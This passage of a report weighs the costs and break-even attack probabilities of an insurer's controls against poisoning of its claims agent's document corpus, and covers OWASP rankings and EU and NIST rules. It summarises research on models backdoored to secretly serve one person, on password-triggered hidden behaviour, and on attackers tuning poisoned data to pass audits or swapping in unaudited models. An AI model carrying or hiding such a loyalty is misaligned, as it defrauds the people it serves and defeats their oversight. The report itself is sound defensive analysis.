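Having staff handle work the agent can no longer complete can cost far more than the other expenses above. At the rate in the forged-rule example, the insurer's agent handles about 60,000 claims a year. If the controls send 5% of them to staff, at ten minutes each, staff would spend 500 hours a year on them. But in the FIDES tests, the share of banking tasks that the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. A drop that large would send nearly 28,000 claims to staff and take about 4,600 hours. Newer models should do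 better, and the insurer's claims differ from the test tasks, so the insurer should measure the drop on its own claims before buying anything. It should also test any ranking by trust, since a strong preference for trusted notes can hide the evidence the agent needs.

Staff also lose time when the agent no longer shows them a document they need. If 200 people each lose five minutes a week for 48 weeks, the insurer loses 800 hours. Some will paste text into emails to get around the controls, so a fall in complaints doesn't show that the labels have improved. The insurer can check for such workarounds by counting how often staff paste or upload documents to the agent.

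### The insurer's yearly budget

The table assumes that staff time costs $60 an hour. Only the three-second delay comes from a test, and the insurer should replace the other assumptions with its own figures.

| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the decision rules | 20,000 rules, 2 minutes each | 667 | $40,000 |
| Second approval of changed rules | 2,000 changes, 10 minutes each | 333 | $20,000 |
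| Claims that the controls send to staff | 5% of 60,000, 10 minutes each | 500 | $30,000 |
| Searching for documents the agent withholds | 200 people, 5 minutes a week | 800 | $48,000 |
| Waiting for answers | 200,000 requests, 3 extra seconds each | 167 | $10,000 |
| Maintaining the software | About 4 hours a week | 200 | $12,000 |
| Total | | 2,667 | $160,000 |

Reviewing the rules accounts for a quarter of the total cost. Two minutes per rule is enough to recognize a familiar rule and confirm its owner, date and label, but not to compare it with related rules. At ten minutes per rule, the review would cost $200,000 and the whole programme $320,000.

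Reviewing all 1,000,000 documents at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. This would require about 19 full-time employees and cost $2 million a year, not including the other items.

### How likely an attack has to be

The insurer doesn't know how likely it is to suffer a poisoning attack. It can still calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a control to pay for itself:

p* = C / (r × L)

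Here C is the yearly cost of the control, L is the loss from a successful attack, and r is the share of that loss the control prevents. The result, p*, is the yearly probability of a successful attack at which the control breaks even. If the real probability is higher, the control saves more than it costs.

Suppose L is $2 million and r is 0.8. Reviewing the rules costs $40,000, so it breaks even at an annual attack probability of 2.5%, or one attack in 40 years. Reviewing everything costs $2 million and breaks even at 125%, so the insurer would lose money on it even if an attack were certain every year.

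The 2.5% figure is too favourable because a label prevents nothing until software enforces it. With the full budget of $160,000, the break-even probability is 10%, or one attack every ten years.

| Change to the assumptions | Reviewing the rules | Full budget | Reviewing every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 10% | 125% |
| Staff time costs $120 an hour | 5% | 20% | 250% |
| Review takes 10 minutes per document | 12.5% | 20% | 625% |
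| The control prevents 40% of the loss | 5% | 20% | 250% |
| The loss is $500,000 | 10% | 40% | 500% |
| The loss is $20 million | 0.25% | 1% | 12.5% |
| Staff review each document every four years | 0.6% | 8% | 31% |

The size of the loss is the hardest input to estimate, and it can change the answer the most. In the forged-rule example, the insurer made 22 payments without an inspection in about 18 days. If each was for $4,200 and every claim was false, it lost $92,400. At that rate, the forgery would have to go unnoticed for more than a year to cost $2 million. With a loss of $92,400, reviewing the rules breaks even at 54%, and the full budget breaks even at over 200%.

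An insurer can roughly estimate L by multiplying the largest payment the agent can make by the number of false claims a day and the days until someone notices, then adding legal costs and the cost of any wrongly refused claims. Catching attacks sooner reduces L, so money spent on checking a sample of paid claims makes the other controls less necessary.

Reviewing everything is even harder to justify if the insurer already reviews the rules. If reviewing the other 980,000 documents raises the share of loss prevented from 80% to 95%, it prevents another $300,000 of loss per attack. That review costs $1.96 million, so it would pay for itself only if there were between six and seven attacks a year.

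Labels also prevent leaks. If B is the yearly saving from that, poisoning only has to justify the rest of the cost:

p* = (C − B) / (r × L)

Suppose the agent has a 10% yearly chance of causing a leak that costs $5 million, and labelling every document prevents 80% of that loss. B is then $400,000, and the break-even probability for reviewing everything falls from 125% to 100%. The break-even probability for the rules hardly changes, because they contain few personal details. The insurer can get much of the same protection more cheaply by copying the permissions already in its file system and setting a minimum confidentiality level for each source.

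Public incident counts are a poor guide to the real probability. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases.

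That explanation is plausible, but the number is still missing. Poisoning may be even harder to count, because a company that never traces a wrong payment to a planted document has nothing to report. The insurer's own fraud records are a better starting point. If the insurer already catches several forged documents a year, the chance that someone will try to deceive the agent is probably higher than 10%, though not every attempt will succeed.

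### Control everything, or only what decides payments?

The case for controlling every document is that a false inspection rule can reach the agent as easily from the canteen's web page as from the claims manual. If the insurer protects only 20,000 documents, an attacker can still tamper with any of the other 980,000.

Sure adds an economic argument for a common layer at companies with many agents. Such a company can build permission checks, approvals and records once and share them, instead of solving the same problems separately for each application. The insurer has only one agent, so it would save little this way.

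The argument is much stronger for a company that trains the most advanced models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons a model so that it secretly works for one person. Once AI matches human experts at AI research, such a model could tamper with its successors' development to give them the same loyalty. Forethought favours a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, which would let the company filter out bad data before training or examine it afterwards. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and has limited confidence in its conclusions. But the arithmetic supports the general point, since a $2 million review breaks even at 0.125% if the loss is $2 billion instead of $2 million.

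The insurer can control every document without reading them all by labeling each of its ten sources according to who can write to it. At a day per source, this takes 80 hours and costs $4,800. Someone has to read a document only before marking it Approved. A classifier could read the rest, but at 95% accuracy it would mislabel about 50,000 documents.

Matching controls to the harm that data could cause lets reviewers focus on the documents where they can prevent the most loss. If the insurer reviewed everything, 98% of the cost would go to the other 980,000 documents, which no payment should depend on. European law similarly sets stricter duties for AI systems that pose higher risks. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity to the level of risk.

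Files that nobody had reason to review can start to affect important decisions without any change to their text, for example when a manager connects an old shared drive to the agent or a developer gives it a new tool for cancelling policies. The insurer therefore has to update its inventory before the agent gets a new source or tool. The software also has to refuse any payment that relies on a rule without an Approved label, because otherwise the attacker can still use the canteen page.

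### Limit the agent or audit the model instead?

Limits on an agent's actions work wherever the poison is, including in the weights of a bought model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises assuming someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and restricting what the model may do and what its output can reach. OWASP also recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP, argues that companies should start with these limits. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power or freedom than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. Bargury thinks the experts' judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

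The insurer could require a person to approve every payment above $2,000. If this affects 3,000 claims a year and each approval takes ten minutes, the requirement costs $30,000 a year. If it reduces the worst loss from $2 million to $500,000, it breaks even when the probability of that loss is 2% a year. That is slightly better than reviewing the rules, which breaks even at 2.5%.

The two controls also reduce each other's value. Whether the insurer starts with the limit or with reviewing the rules, the second control breaks even at 10%, because the first leaves less to lose. An organization that calculates each control's benefit separately and adds the results will therefore overestimate its savings.

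Limits on actions don't stop a claims handler or a customer from believing a false answer. OWASP moved misinformation from ninth to seventh in its 2026 list and counts it among the main threats by number of incidents. An attacker can also submit many small claims below the limit. Some of the most useful limits, such as refusing an account number that came only from an email, need the labels that this approach was supposed to replace.

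Auditing means testing the finished model for hidden behaviour. An audit can find poison however it entered, and it is one of the few checks available to a buyer who can't see the training data. It is also useful against attacks like Phantom Transfer, whose examples look harmless one at a time. In January 2026, Forethought judged that audits based only on a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time.

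Forethought expects auditing alone to become inadequate as models get better at hiding secrets. A behaviour that only a password triggers is especially hard to find. An attacker who can practise against the audit can keep adjusting the poisoned data until it passes. Forethought suggests AI companies may need to keep some details of their audits secret even from their own staff.

The organization also has to make sure the audited model is the one it runs. Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies can't yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another. An attacker who can make that swap doesn't need to poison any data, because they can substitute a model that was never audited.

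Forethought would put about 55% of additional research effort into protecting companies that audit their models but don't track all their training data, and 40% into protecting companies that do both. The first group gets more because companies may have no better protection if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, not because Forethought considers audits without complete data records adequate in the long run.

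A more basic limitation for the insurer is that an audit tests the model on a particular day, while staff and customers change the retrieval corpus every day. No audit of the model would have caught the forged inspection rule, because the model was working normally.

### What laws and standards require

An organization has to meet a legal duty whether or not the control it requires pays for itself. The EU's AI Act includes duties on both data governance and poisoning, but they don't apply yet.

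The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk AI systems to have suitable data governance practices for their training, validation and testing data. These cover how they collected the data, where it came from, and how they labelled and cleaned it. The data has to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". If a system does not involve training a model, the article's quality and governance requirements apply only to the testing data. The article does not mention retrieval corpora or agent memory, so a company could comply with it and still let anyone edit the documents its agent looks up.

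Poisoning comes under a separate article, the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, as well as inputs designed to make a model err. A planted document in a retrieval corpus might count as such an input, but the article doesn't refer to retrieval. The version described here predates amendments made in July 2026, so a company should check the amended text before relying on the exact wording.

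Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. Lawmakers gave two main reasons: the technical standards for complying were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. Articles 10 and 15 now apply from these dates:

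- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

A system on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Annex III covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but does not mention paying home-insurance claims, so the insurer's agent is probably outside these duties. Annex III would cover the same company's health-insurance pricing model.

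The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. It calls each adapted selection of controls an overlay. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five planned uses, including language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The project was called COSAiS until October 2026, when NIST renamed it after an executive order required federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

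The overlays are behind schedule. NIST had planned a first public draft for early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but when it last updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the newest document listed was a discussion outline from January. That outline covers predictive AI, so organizations that run retrieval agents are still waiting for guidance written for them. Adoption will be optional, and organizations may use whichever suggestions they find useful. A related NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, extends checks on suppliers to the provenance and integrity of their data, according to the National Law Review.

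Europe already has a finished security standard for AI, EN 304 223, which the European standards organization ETSI (2026) announced in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems throughout their life. ETSI names data poisoning among the risks that make AI different from ordinary software. The catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard. A buyer can ask a supplier to meet the standard, but compliance would not by itself show that a system satisfies the AI Act.

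OWASP's list is also voluntary. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order, with data and model poisoning fifth and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings ninth. An organization can use the list to check that it hasn't overlooked a type of attack. The ranking is less useful for dividing a budget because it covers language-model applications in general. A company whose agent pays claims based on a searchable corpus may have much more to lose from poisoning than the average company.
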